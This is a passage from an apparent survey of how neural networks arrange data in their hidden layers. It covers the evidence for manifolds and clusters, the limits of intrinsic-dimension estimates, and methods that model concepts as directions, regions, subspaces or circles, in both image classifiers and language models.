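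Samanta and colleagues present this block structure as an alternative to the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse, though the two are compatible for the class means. If each class's mean lies in its own block and all the means have the same length, subtracting the global mean produces exactly the arrangement that neural collapse predicts, as in the example with one unit per digit. CCAR differs from neural collapse in that it ties each class to chosen units and lets the class vary within them.

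They also prove that if the activations and output weights stay strictly within their blocks, a sufficiently small change to the activation vector can't change the network's answer. This guarantee doesn't extend to small changes in the image, because the earlier layers can turn them into large changes in the activations. In the experiments, CCAR was more robust than cross-entropy to random noise and to adversarial images made in a single step, but no more robust to adversarial images refined over 20 steps.

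## Whether hidden layers show manifolds and clusters

Supervised training lowers its loss by separating images with different labels, whether or not the images formed clusters to begin with. A layer that acts like the steep function described earlier can produce two tight groups from images with no gap between them. We would expect separated classes in a late layer even if the cluster assumption were false, so they are weak evidence for it.

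The labels can also determine which directions a network responds to. In a small case study, *Do Neural Networks Learn Structure-Preserving Maps?* (2026) reports that the main direction a network learned had a cosine similarity of 0.002 with the direction in which the inputs varied most, and 0.989 with the main direction of the training targets, mapped back into the input space. The second similarity is high partly because the study used the learned map itself to map the targets' direction back. But the first shows that a network can ignore the largest variation in its inputs.

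### Four controls

Experiments could help distinguish what the images contribute from what the labels contribute by using untrained networks, shuffled labels, classes withheld from training, or networks trained without labels.

An untrained network's weights don't depend on labels, so any class structure in its layers comes from the images and the architecture. According to the survey *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017), layers with random weights preserve much of the arrangement of low-dimensional data and separate points according to the angles between them. If images of different classes already lie at large angles to each other, random layers keep them apart.

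But random layers can also make classes easier to read than they were in the input, so an untrained network is a useful comparison but not a neutral one. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2025) model the data as a union of low-dimensional subspaces and prove that a single nonlinear layer with random weights makes them linearly separable with high probability. The architecture alone can also create a cluster. *Batch Normalization Decomposed* (2024) examines untrained networks with batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales each unit's outputs over a batch of images. From layer to layer, the batch converges to a single cluster, except for one image that moves far away in a perpendicular direction.

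If a network reproduces all of its shuffled training labels, its last hidden layer must separate groups of images that have nothing in common. Separation of training images is therefore weak evidence that the groups reflect the data, and only new images can test whether they do. Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes passed this test when they recovered the true digits from networks trained on wrong labels, though probes of untrained networks sometimes did as well.

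Testing on classes withheld from training is more informative, because the network has not been trained with labels to group them. Yoo, Lee and colleagues, in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2025), trained networks on some types of car, bird, household product or clothing, and tested them on other types. Their score is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour in the hidden space is of the same type. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights.

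| Trained on | Tested on cars | Birds | Products | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 27.0 | 8.9 | 27.7 | 19.8 |
| Birds | 14.1 | 12.5 | 29.9 | 18.7 |
| Products | 17.5 | 9.8 | 36.6 | 30.8 |
| Clothing | 14.2 | 8.3 | 31.4 | 47.9 |

The network did best on each domain when trained on other classes from that domain. After learning to tell some cars apart, it matched unfamiliar cars correctly 27% of the time, compared with 14% after training on birds. The training labels affected how clearly the hidden space showed differences that were already present in the images.

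Yoo and colleagues explain this with a two-layer network after one training step. In their model, images of an unseen class lie closer together the more the class aligns with a direction that separates the training classes. Two unseen classes move apart if they fall on opposite sides of a training boundary and closer together if they fall on the same side. A hidden layer may therefore show no clusters among unseen classes even if the images have them.

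Results from training without labels are the most direct answer to the objection. The deep belief networks mentioned earlier separated the MNIST digits without labels. On a larger scale, Caron, Touvron and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet without labels in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). They used labels only afterwards, in a nearest-neighbour rule on the network's output vectors, which classified 78.3% of held-out images correctly.

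This kind of training still involves human choices. It teaches the network to produce similar vectors for different crops of one photograph, and most ImageNet photographs show one main object. Good nearest-neighbour accuracy also doesn't require gaps between classes. On the line segment from the earlier example, whose two halves belong to different classes, only points right at the boundary can have a nearest neighbour from the other class.

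### Estimated dimension from layer to layer

The main evidence for manifolds in hidden layers comes from estimates of intrinsic dimension. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues applied TwoNN, a two-nearest-neighbour estimator, to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories, estimated the dimension of each category at many layers, and averaged the results.

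The estimate rose in the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet networks, it peaked at 100 to 120 between a fifth and two fifths of the way through. Ansuini and colleagues made a separate estimate for the last hidden layer, using about 2,000 images of all categories. It ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, in layers of 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower estimate had lower error rates on test images (correlation 0.94).

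PCA gave much higher dimensions than TwoNN. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, PCA needed about 200 components to keep 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. Ansuini and colleagues also drew points from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. The TwoNN estimate for these points was about a hundred times higher, so the activations are not just a flat cloud with that covariance. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the activations lie on curved manifolds. However, many small flat clusters that extend in different directions would also have a low local dimension and need many PCA components overall.

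They also ran two of the controls. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimate hardly changed from layer to layer. In the second half of a small network trained on MNIST, it rose when the labels were shuffled and fell when they were correct. Training therefore causes the rise and fall, and the final fall seems to depend on labels that the network can generalise from. It is harder to tell whether the estimate measures dimension.

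### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer show that the true dimension can never rise from one layer to the next in almost all common networks. Their argument relies on these layers being *Lipschitz*, which means that there is some constant L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y. In other words, the layer f never increases a distance by more than a factor of L. Weighted sums, ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), pooling and the usual kinds of normalisation all have this property, and so does any chain of them. Attention, the operation that transformers use to combine vectors, has it as long as the inputs stay within fixed limits, as pixel values do.

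Suppose the images around x fill a d-dimensional set evenly. A ball of small radius ρ around x then contains a share of the images proportional to ρ^d. The layer moves all of these images to within Lρ of f(x), so the ball of radius Lρ around f(x) contains at least as large a share. If the activations fill a set of dimension d′, this second share is proportional to (Lρ)^d′. For some constants a and b, we therefore have

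a(Lρ)^d′ ≥ bρ^d

for every small ρ. If d′ were larger than d, the left side would shrink faster than the right side as ρ approached zero, and the inequality would fail. So d′ is at most d. Continuity alone would not be enough, since some continuous curves fill an entire square, but those curves are not Lipschitz.

The rising estimates in the early layers therefore cannot be tracking the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer's result rules out the usual defence that the estimator is too low but still gets the trend right. If the estimator always returned half the true dimension, for example, its estimates could not rise either.

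The contradiction remains even if the data lie on a union of manifolds, because the proof concerns only a small neighbourhood of each point and so applies to each manifold separately. When Schulte and Rügamer plotted the dimension estimates for seven ImageNet categories separately, the estimates still rose in the early layers of ResNet-34 and the other convolutional networks. Images from different classes could really differ in dimension, but estimates from a hidden layer do not measure those differences reliably.

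### What the estimates measure instead

The estimators use only the ratios between the distances to a point's neighbours, so multiplying every distance by 5 would leave the estimate unchanged. Adding 5 to every distance would change it. In the earlier example, neighbours at distances 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.4 gave an estimate of about 2. If a layer adds 5 to each, giving 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.4, the ratios move closer to 1 and the estimate rises to about 7.6.

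Schulte and Rügamer found this pattern in three language models from 2023 and 2024. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest neighbour and to the 64th nearest grew by similar amounts. The number of units can't explain this, because every layer in these models has 4,096. The average angle between activation vectors hardly changed, so it can't explain the growth either. The vectors got longer from layer to layer, but in convolutional networks they tended to get shorter, and stretching all the vectors equally would not affect the ratios.

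The estimates most closely followed an entropy,

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. If two directions have half the variance each, S is 0.69. If one has 90% and the other 10%, S is 0.33. In language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers, this entropy and the estimated dimension changed in similar ways across the layers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

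An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues supports this interpretation. They changed the brightness of each MNIST image by adding one random number to all its pixels. This adds a way for the images to vary, so it can't lower their true dimension. But the estimated dimension fell from about 13 to about 3, because brightness now dominated the distances between images. When they trained a network on these images, the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell, as in the larger networks. Without the brightness changes, there was no initial rise. A layer that removes most of the differences in brightness lets other differences between images affect the distances again, which raises the estimate without adding a dimension.

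One result from Ansuini and colleagues fits less well. They counted the principal components needed for 90% of the variance, which is also a measure of how the variance is spread. This count changed across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks, but the nearest-neighbour estimate did not. Schulte and Rügamer compared entropy with the estimates only in trained networks, so entropy may not account for the effect of training.

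The theorem also limits what we could conclude from a correct estimate. If the images of a class lie on a low-dimensional manifold, their activations have a low dimension in every layer, even with random weights. But activations can have a low dimension even when the images don't, because a layer can map every image of a class to a single point, which has dimension zero, as in complete neural collapse.

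### Paths and holes

In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh studied whether each class forms a connected region. They took 25 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, with both images in a pair from the same class, and looked for a path between them along which a ResNet-50 always predicted that class. They first tried a straight line. If the prediction changed along it, they used the *nudged elastic band* method, which places a series of points along the line and moves them to where the network gives the class a higher score, while simulated springs keep them spread out.

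All 25 pairs had a path. Between the original images, 19 pairs had a straight path and 6 needed a bent one. In an early hidden layer, 14 had a straight path and 11 needed a bent one. In the last hidden layer, all 25 had a straight path.

The result for the last hidden layer follows from simple algebra. The network answers c wherever

(w_c − w_k) · h + b_c − b_k > 0 for every other class k

where w and b are the output layer's weights and constants. If two activation vectors satisfy these conditions, so does every point on the line between them. The 25 straight paths would therefore exist in any network with this kind of output layer, even an untrained one, as long as both images of each pair got the same answer.

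The results for the other layers don't follow automatically, but 25 pairs is a small sample. If one pair in ten had no path, there would still be a 7% chance of finding paths for all 25. More importantly, a point counts as part of the class whenever the network classifies it that way. A path between two photographs of cats could pass through unrecognizable images, provided the network classifies them as cats. Real cat photographs could form two separate groups and still pass this test. So the test is about the regions that the network assigns to a class, and these can be much larger than the set of real images in them.

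Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim examined the shape formed by the data points themselves in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They used *Betti numbers*, which count the separate pieces of a shape and its holes of various dimensions. A ring, for example, has one piece and one hole. For a finite sample, these counts depend on how close two points must be to be treated as connected, so the method considers a range of distances.

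In networks that distinguished two classes almost perfectly, the Betti numbers of both classes fell as the data passed through the layers. They nearly always ended at the simplest possible values, those of a single piece with no holes. They fell faster with ReLU units than with a smooth alternative.

A continuous layer can't split a connected piece, but it can merge separate ones. Suppose the images of class A have values near −2 and 2 on some scale, and those of class B have values near 0. The outputs of two ReLU units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to |x|, which moves both parts of class A near 2, so its two clusters become one. The more a network simplifies the data in this way, the less we can infer from its late layers about the data's original shape, including how many clusters each class had.

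### Clusters between and within classes

The links between images in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, which increasingly join images of the same class in deeper layers, come from writing each activation vector as a combination of the others,

h_i ≈ Σ c_ij h_j, summed over j ≠ i

using as few vectors as possible. If the vectors lie in several low-dimensional subspaces, the shortest combination for h_i tends to use vectors from the same subspace. Large coefficients c_ij therefore link images that share a subspace, even if they are far apart within it. Saini, Shiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations*, take the same approach to the geometry of hidden layers. But stronger links within classes are just what training on the labels should produce, so they don't get around the circularity.

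Clusters inside a class are better evidence, because the training labels don't distinguish them. In the earlier experiment, for example, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu recovered ten classes from a network trained on five merged labels. Random groupings would not have matched the original classes, so this structure came from the images.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer connect such clusters to performance on new images in *Intraclass Clustering* (2021). They devised four measures of how strongly a network groups the training images within each class, based on single neurons or whole layers. They trained many networks that differed in learning rate, batch size, depth, width and other settings. All four measures predicted well which networks would generalise better, and Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer suggest that forming these clusters helps a network generalise.

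The experiments show a correlation, so grouping similar training images together may not be what helps a network classify new ones. Some settings may let a network learn features that many images share, such as wheels or fur. Those features would help it classify new images and would also cause the grouping.

### When a layer preserves the clusters in its input

Clusters in a network's hidden layers are better evidence about the data if we know that the network preserves the clusters in its input. In *Some Neural Networks Inherently Preserve Subspace Clustering Structure*, Rupashree, Baskar and Pimentel-Alarcón (2026) derive conditions under which a network preserves this structure and bounds on how well it does so. They also report that some networks meet these conditions after ordinary training.

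According to PaperNotes' *Some Neural Networks Inherently Preserve Subspace Clustering Structure*, an unofficial summary of the work, each cluster in the theorem lies in its own linear subspace. The inputs are the columns of a matrix X, and P(X) is the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the rows of X. If no subspace overlaps with the span of the others, the entry of P(X) for two inputs from different clusters is zero. For example, take the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) from one cluster and (0, 1) and (0, 3) from another. Then

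X = [1 2 0 0; 0 0 1 3]

P(X) = [0.2 0.4 0 0; 0.4 0.8 0 0; 0 0 0.1 0.3; 0 0 0.3 0.9]

with semicolons between the rows. The two blocks of non-zero entries are the two clusters.

Multiplying X by a weight matrix W leaves P(X) unchanged, provided W doesn't send any nonzero vector in the span of the inputs to zero. Applying ReLU afterwards can merge clusters. For example, W = [1 1; −1 −2] moves the first cluster to multiples of (1, −1) and the second to multiples of (1, −2). ReLU then replaces the negative numbers with zero, which puts both clusters on the line through (1, 0) and makes them indistinguishable.

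The theorem limits this damage. Let Z be the noise in the inputs and Y = max(0, WX) the layer's output. PaperNotes gives the condition as

δ > (C√r / ε) × max(‖Z‖, ‖WZ‖, ‖Y − WX‖)

Here r is the total dimension of the subspaces, C is a constant, and δ is a spectral gap, which measures how clearly the main directions stand out from the rest. The three terms on the right measure the noise, the noise after multiplication by the weights, and the amount the ReLU removes. If the condition holds, every entry of the output's projection matrix is within ε/2 of its value for the noise-free inputs.

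This condition is strict. One synthetic example has four clusters of 100 inputs, with each cluster in a four-dimensional subspace, so r is 16. The diagonal entries of the projection matrix average 4/100, or 0.04, so ε should be no larger than that for the entries to be distinguishable from zero. If C is √27, as in PaperNotes, the gap must then be more than 500 times the largest of the three terms.

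The condition is easiest to meet when the layer transforms its inputs simply. If all the inputs and weights are positive, ReLU changes nothing and the clusters remain. But the layer is then a matrix multiplication, which can't make classes linearly separable if they weren't already. In the synthetic experiments that PaperNotes describes, fully connected networks trained to reconstruct their inputs met the condition more often as training went on. Clustering the activations of a small convolutional network and a small transformer still worked well, but neither network preserved the original structure, so the result doesn't cover the main kinds of network used for photographs.

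Real images may not fit the theorem's assumptions either. *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that real-world data often deviate from a union of subspaces. *Unsupervised Manifold Linearizing and Clustering* (2023) reports that even the images of a single MNIST digit do not lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The theorem also assumes that the inputs have clusters, so it can't be used to show that they do.

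### Language models and the manifold assumption

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. The vocabulary is finite, so the embeddings are a finite set of points, which has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer extend this argument to the hidden layers. One could list all prompts of finite length in a sequence, and therefore also the activation vectors they produce. Any set of points that one can list this way also has dimension zero.

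The number of possible digital images is finite too. Schulte and Rügamer argue that images differ from words because pixels approximate light that varies continuously, so an image halfway between two others makes sense, while a word halfway between two others doesn't exist. Still, embeddings with a dimension of zero in this strict sense could lie close to some smooth surface, as dots on a balloon do.

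Robinson, Dey and Chiang test this looser claim in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025). They start from the rule behind the dimension estimates, that the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^d. Their statistical test is more permissive and allows each token's neighbourhood to have separate dimensions for signal and noise. In several open-source language models, many tokens failed even this test, which is strong evidence against a single smooth manifold for the whole vocabulary. Other tokens may still have simple neighbourhoods, and the test covers the embeddings that enter the model, not the hidden layers that combine them.

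### A verdict on each assumption

Hidden layers add almost no support to the manifold assumption for images. Low-dimensional images would produce low-dimensional activations in any ordinary network, but a network that collapses its classes could also produce them from high-dimensional images. The available estimates also don't track the dimension of activations. Support for the assumption therefore has to come from the images themselves, where even a biased estimate of dimension is far below the number of pixels. For token embeddings, the evidence is against the assumption, at least in the form of one smooth manifold.

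The evidence for the cluster assumption is somewhat stronger. Networks group images by categories that their training labels did not distinguish, and sometimes without any labels, so the categories correspond to real similarities between images. But the assumption also requires that few images lie between the classes, which none of these experiments measured. A more direct test would use a model trained without the labels to estimate how common images are along paths from one class to another.

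## How concepts are arranged in hidden layers

An image classifier's labels are for whole objects, such as zebras, rather than properties, such as stripes. The network may still respond to stripes, because they help it distinguish zebras from horses. Researchers call such a property a *concept* and usually define it with two sets of images, one with the property and one without it. They then look for the concept in a hidden layer, much as they would look for a class. The concept might correspond to a direction in the hidden space, a region, a subspace of several dimensions or a curved manifold.

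### Concepts as directions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, represent a concept as a single direction. To find the direction for stripes, for example, they run photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network, then train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activation vectors in one layer. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. For some concepts, 30 photographs were enough.

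The classifier is only a probe, so Kim and colleagues also measure how the network's answer would respond to more of the concept. If f_k(h) is the score that the remaining layers give class k for the activation vector h, the sensitivity is

S = ∇f_k(h) · v

The gradient ∇f_k(h) gives how fast the class score changes as each unit's output increases. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The *TCAV score* (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

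Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if both sets are random. So Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In the image network GoogLeNet, this removed a spurious link between dots and zebras but kept the link between stripes and zebras. The method also linked red to fire engines and arms to dumbbells.

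TCAV was tested on networks trained on images with captions such as "cab" written on them. The captions were correct more often for some networks than for others, and testing each network on images without captions showed whether it relied on the caption or the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched this result. Fifty people who tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a prediction is sensitive to, were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

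The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. For the last hidden layer, f_k is a weighted sum of the activations, so its gradient with respect to them is the same for every image. The score at that layer can therefore only be 0 or 1, unless S is exactly zero.

### Concepts as regions

A direction can detect a concept only if a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that nothing in training favors this arrangement. Suppose tigers lie at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these classes from the other three, but no line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

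They allow a concept to occupy several separate clusters. Their assumption is that nearby points in a dense part of the hidden space should agree on whether the concept is present, which is the smoothness assumption of semi-supervised learning applied to a hidden layer. The *concept density* at h is

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, h⁺) − average of κ(h, h⁻)

where h⁺ runs over the examples with the concept and h⁻ over those without it. The kernel κ is a measure of closeness, such as exp(−‖h − h′‖²). With one example of each animal, the density is about 0.48 at the tigers' position, −0.48 at the lions' and zero at the centre. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw the region with a support vector classifier that uses a similar kernel but needs to store fewer examples.

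They tested networks that classify digits, heartbeats and 200 species of bird. For each concept, they used 200 examples with it and 200 without it. The regions classified held-out examples more accurately than CAVs did, especially in later layers. They also measured the share of each class's images that fall inside a concept's region. Across pairs of classes and concepts, the correlation between this share and the share that people had annotated as having the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds. The correlations between TCAV scores and the annotated share were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

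The design of this second comparison favours regions. The share of images inside a region measures how often the concept is present, whereas a TCAV score measures whether more of the concept would raise the class's score. A network might encode that nearly all crows have black wings without using this to recognise crows. A TCAV score can therefore be right even if it doesn't match the annotations.

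Crabbé and van der Schaar also chose concepts that follow directly from the class. For example, whether a digit contains a loop depends mostly on which digit it is. A flexible classifier can detect loops by covering the separate clusters of 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s, even if the network doesn't represent any feature they share. One could check this by leaving out the 9s when fitting the classifier's region. A region that only covered separate clusters would probably miss the 9s, whereas a direction shared by all looped digits could include them.

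Full neural collapse would also remove the problem with tigers and zebras. The centred means of four collapsed classes are the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any two corners from the other two. With any number of collapsed classes, a hyperplane can separate any group of them from the rest. A concept that depends only on the class should therefore need a curved boundary only where collapse is incomplete or the layer has too few units.

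Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on data from 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Classifiers with a flat boundary could identify each of the five official cancer grades from the last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy. The researchers describe this as the network rediscovering the grading system. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so such a classifier might have identified it nearly as well from an untrained network.

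### Clusters that nobody named

If concepts can be clusters, an algorithm could find the clusters and people could name them afterwards. In a small 2025 study, *In Search of Meaning*, Bíla and Farkaš compared this approach with using human-defined concepts in a three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST. At each layer, they fitted regions for four human-defined visual concepts. They also grouped the same activation vectors with a clustering algorithm, without fixing the number of clusters, and fitted a region to each cluster. The classifiers for clusters were more accurate than those for human-defined concepts, and both improved in layers closer to the output.

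The first result follows largely from the method, because the algorithm groups vectors that are close together and the classifier then predicts the cluster from a vector's position. Bíla and Farkaš note that the examples of a human concept may instead be scattered.

A classifier could predict the clusters accurately even if they aren't real. If an algorithm divided 1,000 points spread evenly along a line into four consecutive groups, a classifier could predict a new point's group almost perfectly. A fairer test would find the clusters in one network and try to predict them from another network's activations. People defined the human concepts without looking at the hidden layer, so the rising accuracy for these concepts is better evidence that the network arranges images by something people recognise. However, this rise could again follow from the separation of the digits.

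### Concepts as subspaces and curves

A concept such as "shirt" covers many colours and patterns, so one direction may not be enough to represent it. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, treat the activations at each position in a convolutional layer as a separate vector. They group vectors that can be written as combinations of a few others in the same group, then fit a subspace to each group with PCA. In photographs that an image network classifies as basketball, this produced separate concepts for shirts, heads, the ball and the gym. Single PCA directions for the same photographs were harder to interpret, and none picked out the ball.

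The comparison changes both the clustering and the number of dimensions, because the single directions came from PCA on all the vectors, without clustering. Keeping the clusters and reducing each to one direction would show how much the extra dimensions matter.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023), from the same group, relates the subspaces to the network's output. It splits the last hidden layer's vector h into one part per concept, plus a remainder, and multiplies each part by the output weights w. For example, if one concept is the line through (1, 0) and another is the line through (1, 1), then h = (3, 1) splits into (2, 0) and (1, 1). If w = (1, 2), these parts contribute 2 and 3, which add up to the class score of 5 (leaving out the constant). Perpendicular projections onto the two lines would contribute 3 and 6, which add up to more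 than 5 because they count some of the vector twice.

The contributions always add up to the score, so they leave out nothing that affects the answer. But the same would be true of randomly chosen subspaces, as long as none overlaps with the span of the others. The 2023 paper also reports that far fewer subspaces than single directions are needed to account for a given share of the model's predictions. This is partly because a direction covers only one dimension, while a subspace can cover many. Five ten-dimensional subspaces, for example, cover 50 dimensions.

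Vielhaben and colleagues mention curved manifolds as a possible extension for layers followed by nonlinear operations. The table compares all four models of a concept.

| Model | Suits | Misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Concepts that change the activations in the same way in every image | Concepts in clusters on opposite sides, like the striped animals |
| Region | Any combination of clusters in the examples | Clusters that the examples did not include |
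| Subspace | Concepts with varied appearances that share a few directions | Different concepts that occupy the same plane |
| Curved manifold | Concepts with an order or a cycle, such as dates | Stretches of the curve with few examples |

### The direction that detects and the direction that encodes

Even when a concept has a single direction, "the direction of stripes" can mean either the direction that best indicates whether stripes are present or the direction in which the activations move when stripes are added. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that these two directions can differ considerably.

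Suppose a layer has two units, and a concept adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second. An unrelated property, such as brightness, adds either 2 or −2 to both. The possible activation vectors are then (2, 2) and (−2, −2) without the concept, and (3, 2) and (−1, −2) with it.

The concept is encoded along (1, 0), but the first unit alone is a poor detector, because its value is 2 in an image without the concept and −1 in an image with it. Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the brightness and gives 0 without the concept and 1 with it. The best detecting direction is therefore (1, −1), which is at 45 degrees to the encoding direction and gives the second unit as large a weight as the first, although the second unit carries no information about the concept.

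Brain researchers met the same problem earlier, when they tried to locate a signal from a decoder's weights. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder can give weight to places with no relevant signal simply to cancel out noise they share with other places. A formula from Haufe and colleagues, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* also uses, converts detecting weights w into an encoding direction a:

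a = Σw / Var(w · h)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, Σ has rows (4.25, 4) and (4, 4), and w = (1, −1), so Σw = (0.25, 0). The variance of w · h is 0.25, and a is (1, 0).

If labels t are available, one can skip the detector and compute

a = Cov(h, t) / Var(t)

For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the mean activation vector with the concept minus the mean without it. In the example, the means are (1, 0) and (0, 0).

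Pahde and colleagues tested both directions by adding concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness on X-rays of hands. They measured the true change by comparing the activations for the same image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to this change than the weights of a linear classifier were, although the weights separated the images better.

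The choice of direction matters for TCAV scores, which normally use the detecting direction. Suppose a class's score in the example equals the second unit's output. Adding the concept never changes that unit, so the true sensitivity is zero. But the detecting direction has a negative second entry, so S is negative for every image and, going by the TCAV score, the concept would seem to count against the class. Likewise, an edit to an activation vector should add (1, 0), which turns (2, 2) into (3, 2). Adding (1, −1) would give (3, 1), which no image produces.

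### Concepts that occur together

The difference of means also has a weakness: it mixes correlated concepts. Suppose a layer encodes beards along (1, 0) and neckties along (0, 1), and that half the faces in a dataset have beards and half have neckties. Three quarters of the bearded faces have a necktie, compared with a quarter of the others. Subtracting the mean for the other faces from the mean for bearded faces then gives (1, 0.5), and the corresponding vector for neckties is (0.5, 1). The angle between these vectors is only 37 degrees, although the layer encodes the two concepts in perpendicular directions. Adding the beard vector to a face's representation would also shift it by 0.5 along the necktie direction.

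Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found many such overlaps in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels for 40 attributes. To separate the concepts, they fit all the vectors together and add the penalty

‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where each row of C is one concept's vector, scaled to length one. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between the vectors, so the penalty is zero only when every pair is perpendicular. In 300 rounds of training, the vectors became almost or completely perpendicular, while their AUROC as detectors stayed largely the same. When Erogullari and colleagues used the original necktie vector to edit a face with an image generator, it could add a moustache as well. The new vector added the necktie alone.

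In the beard example, making the vectors perpendicular would recover the true encoding only because the true directions are perpendicular. Vielhaben and colleagues note that networks generally have no mechanism to make them so. If beards and neckties were independent in the data but encoded along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the differences of means would already be right, and the penalty would distort them. A steady AUROC would not reveal the mistake, since a vector can detect a concept well without pointing along its encoding direction.

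Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, avoid this assumption by learning a detecting vector and an encoding vector for each concept. Their penalty makes each detecting vector perpendicular to the encoding vectors of the other concepts, but the encoding vectors need not be perpendicular to each other. For example, if two concepts have encoding vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the detecting vector (1, −0.75) responds to the first concept but not the second.

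Doumanoglou and colleagues also apply the covariance formula only to image patches that contain the concept, comparing weak examples with strong ones. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so over all patches the two concepts are negatively correlated and each biases the other's direction. Using only patches that contain the concept removes this bias if, among those patches, the strength of one concept is independent of the strength of the others.

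### Directions and categories in language models

The idea that networks encode concepts as directions is called the *linear representation hypothesis*, and much of the research on it concerns language models. Park, Choe and Veitch made it precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its last hidden vector h and that word's output vector u. If gender has a direction, the differences u("queen") − u("king") and u("woman") − u("man") should be nearly parallel.

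The angle between two such directions isn't fixed by the model's behaviour, however. One could transform all the output vectors by an invertible matrix and apply the opposite transformation to h. The model would make the same predictions, but the angles would change. Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ y

They choose this product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, are perpendicular. The same matrix, Cov(u)⁻¹, converts the direction that detects a concept in h into one that can be added to h to change the concept. The distinction between detecting and encoding therefore exists in language models too. Their experiments on Llama 2 supported this account for a range of concepts.

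In a second paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park and colleagues extended the theory to categories with several members. The extended theory predicts that mammals, birds, reptiles and fish form the corners of a tetrahedron, and that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal". They tested these predictions on Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 related concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy.

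The tetrahedron is weak evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form one. Perpendicular steps are more specific, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so the results need comparing with those from random groups of words. Naowarat and colleagues also caution that work of this kind usually picks vectors that separate the concept's values well, but several different subspaces can do that, and the geometry of one may not hold for the others.

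### Circles and longer curves

Some concepts have a cyclic order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. They grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by similarity and looked for groups whose combined activity could not be split into independent or mutually exclusive parts.

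Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle. Along the direction that points to Monday, Monday has the value 1, while Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62. A single direction therefore can't put the days in order. But seven directions, one per day, can detect every day perfectly, because the days are the corners of a polygon. A researcher who trained seven linear probes would see perfect scores and could fail to notice that the days form a circle.

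The circle also affects interventions. Moving an activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday takes it close to the centre, where no day lies. At the midpoint, the activation is only about 22% as far from the centre as the days are.

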